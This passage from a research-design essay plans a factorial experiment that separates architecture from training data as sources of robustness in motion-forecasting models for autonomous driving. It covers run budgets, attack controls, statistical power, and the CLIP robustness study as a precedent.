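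Equal parameter counts don't guarantee a fair comparison. A network cut far below its intended size may need a different learning rate, and a network that processes the scene once per road user does more computation with the same parameters. The team should therefore give each model the same tuning budget and report its computation. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* offers a precedent from general time-series forecasting. It repeated both the training and the choice of settings for five architectures on four datasets, with three random seeds and a fixed budget. The leading architecture stayed the same in all 12 comparisons.

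Motion predictors may be less stable, given how widely AutoBot's results varied in Schumann's nine-fold test, so five repeats would be safer. Each repeat would use a new random start and a new random draw of scenes, and all six models would train on the same draw so that no architecture benefits from a lucky sample. Training would stop when the error on held-out scenes from the training cities stops falling. With a fixed number of steps, a model would see each scene sixteen times as often in a set of 5,000 as in a set of 80,000, and the resulting overfitting could be mistaken for an effect of dataset size.

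### Testing without rewarding the wrong thing

Testing needs no further training, so the experiment would test every trained network on unused scenes from the training cities, scenes from the two held-out cities, and the rounD roundabouts, which are further from the training data.

The team would also test every network with attacks built against that network, which STEP did for only some of its networks. A network can resist its own attack because its gradients give the search poor directions, so the team should add attacks built against the other architectures and record the worst error that any attack causes. FJMP is missing from the list of models partly because the team could not build attacks against it.

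The tests would also include the control that STEP lacked, tracks that have gone through the processing but not the attack. It splits the rise in error into two parts:

$$e_{\text{attack}} - e_{\text{clean}} = \big(e_{\text{smooth}} - e_{\text{clean}}\big) + \big(e_{\text{attack}} - e_{\text{smooth}}\big) .$$

The first bracket is the damage done by processing the track. The second is the damage done by the attack, and only this one measures adversarial robustness.

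The team would report the error under each test, its rise in metres and in per cent, and effective robustness, which is how much better a network does than its ordinary accuracy predicts. That prediction comes from a line fitted to many networks of different accuracy. This design would include such a range, because networks trained on 5,000 scenes should be much less accurate than those trained on 80,000. The team should measure ordinary accuracy on a common test covering all four training cities as well as on each network's own test. Otherwise a network trained in an easy city would seem to lose more accuracy when tested in another city.

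For each test, the team could then fit

$$\log e = \mu + a_i + n_j + m_k + (an)_{ij} + (am)_{ik} + (nm)_{jk} + \varepsilon ,$$

where $a_i$ is the effect of model $i$, $n_j$ that of the number of scenes and $m_k$ that of the mix. The terms in brackets are the interactions between pairs of factors, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation between repeats. The logarithm makes the effects percentages. If architecture is what matters, the differences between the four equal-sized models should be large and their interactions small. If resemblance is, the best mix should change from test to test and follow the measured distances.

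### How many runs it would take

Six models and seven training sets make 42 combinations, and training each one five times takes 210 runs. The best settings may change with the amount of data, so tuning means trying six settings for each model at each of the three dataset sizes. That adds 108 runs, for a total of 318.

A smaller version could drop several combinations:

- The two larger Wayformers could train only on the four-city mix, which removes eight combinations. Capacity matters mainly for how much a model gains from extra data.
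- City B could lose its 5,000-scene set, which removes four more. The other two mixes already show the effect of number at that scale.
- Tuning could skip the 20,000-scene sets and use settings between those found for 5,000 and 80,000, which saves 36 runs.

Running each of the remaining 30 combinations three times, plus 72 tuning runs, reduces the total to 162 runs. The team should keep all four equal-sized architectures on all three 20,000-scene sets, because 20,000 scenes is the only size at which the experiment compares all three mixes.

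Fewer repeats make interactions harder to detect. If the errors of repeated runs have a standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two models on one training set, each averaged over $r$ repeats, has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/r}$. An interaction compares four averages, so its standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{4/r}$, about 1.4 times as large. If $\sigma$ is 5%, the standard error of an interaction is 4.5% with five repeats and 5.8% with three. An interaction of 10% would be detectable with five repeats and doubtful with three. Overall differences between architectures are easier to measure, because each architecture's average covers all the training sets.

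These runs are tiny compared with Waymo's scaling study. Most of the work would probably go into making four code bases read identical data. Schumann's software already does much of this. It includes ADAPT, AutoBot and Wayformer, though QCNet would have to be added. It can also split data by location, and it trains and tests every feasible combination that the user lists in one file.

### The CLIP precedent

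Researchers in image recognition faced a similar puzzle after OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. CLIP is a family of models trained on 400 million images to match images with their captions. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy, but CLIP lost about 6. CLIP differed from earlier models in so many ways that researchers could not tell which difference made its loss smaller.

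*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) lists five possible causes of the difference: the size of the training set, its mix of images, the use of captions in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive objective, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" isolated the effect of captions by recovering the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. It trained one network on the captions and another on the class labels, using the same images and the same image encoder. When accuracy on shifted data was plotted against accuracy on ordinary data, both networks fell on roughly the same line, so the captions had added no robustness. Starting from OpenAI's trained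 text encoder raised accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

Next, they switched to about 15 million captioned Flickr photos, on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it with class labels for the 11% of photos whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. Without a language model, the network kept most of the robustness. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on the same photos.

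The other possible causes explained the robustness no better. More than a hundred variations of the prompts changed effective robustness only as much as mixing the model with a random guesser would. Contrastive training on ImageNet alone produced little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues attributed the robustness to the more diverse training images.

They ran no new tests of dataset size, architecture or model size, and ruled these out based on earlier studies. They also varied the candidate causes one at a time without testing every combination, so they could have missed an interaction. They did not measure diversity either. Flickr photos may have helped because they resemble the shifted test images rather than because they are diverse. The nearby city in the proposed experiment is meant to resolve the same ambiguity.

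Later work has left the question less settled than the paper's title suggests. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls it an open question which of CLIP's differences from other models explains its robustness, though it stresses that researchers must control for the training images. It also notes that the supporting experiments used models of low accuracy. Fang's team also measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, which Shi and colleagues showed can make models trained on Flickr photos look more robust than they are.

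The method carries over to motion forecasting better than the conclusion does. Teams can train different models on identical scenes without captions or class labels, because the recorded future is the correct answer. But image networks of different designs receive the same pixels, whereas motion predictors receive tracks and maps that a developer has already converted into some coordinate frame and format. That choice can build in knowledge that an image network would have to learn. Road-aligned coordinates removed most of the difference in robustness between three predictors without any new data, although the test suited those coordinates.

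Driving datasets are also much narrower than the web. All the training data in the proposed experiment would come from four American cities, so a small effect of diversity there would not show that diversity is unimportant at a larger scale. The CLIP experiments covered natural shifts such as sketches and unusual backgrounds but deliberately left out adversarial perturbations, so they do not help explain why ADAPT resists attacks.

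### Can architecture and data be separated at all?

A sceptic could object that robustness can't be divided into a share from architecture and a share from data, because the best architecture depends on the amount of data. A rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height for the same reason. The scaling studies support the premise that the best architecture depends on the amount of data. Waymo's best model size grew with the training budget, and in the work of Wang and colleagues, extra data removed most of the advantage of one coordinate frame over another.

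Although the objection rules out statements such as "robustness is 60% architecture", we can still measure what a particular change would do. For example, we can calculate how much a rectangle's area grows when it becomes a metre wider if we know its height. In the same way, a factorial experiment can show how much a developer with 20,000 scenes would reduce error by switching from AutoBot to ADAPT, and how much by collecting 60,000 more scenes. The interaction terms measure how much the effect of each change depends on the other.

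Doubling a rectangle's width doubles its area at any height, so the effects of width and height separate completely on a percentage scale. Some interactions between architecture and data may also disappear once the team takes logarithms. Where the ranking of the models reverses, as it did for MTR and AutoBot in UniTraj, there is no single answer, and the useful result is the amount or kind of data at which the reversal happens.

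Yao and colleagues suspected that task difficulty and noise caused the poor transfer from Waymo. Both are tied to the dataset, so they are hard to vary separately. Splitting one dataset by city avoids much of this problem, although cities still differ in weather, speed and traffic density all at once.

The estimates would also hold only for the range the experiment covers. An architecture that leads at every size from 5,000 to 80,000 scenes could still fall behind on Waymo's 541 million examples. A company with that much data would have to repeat the experiment at its own scale, with larger models.
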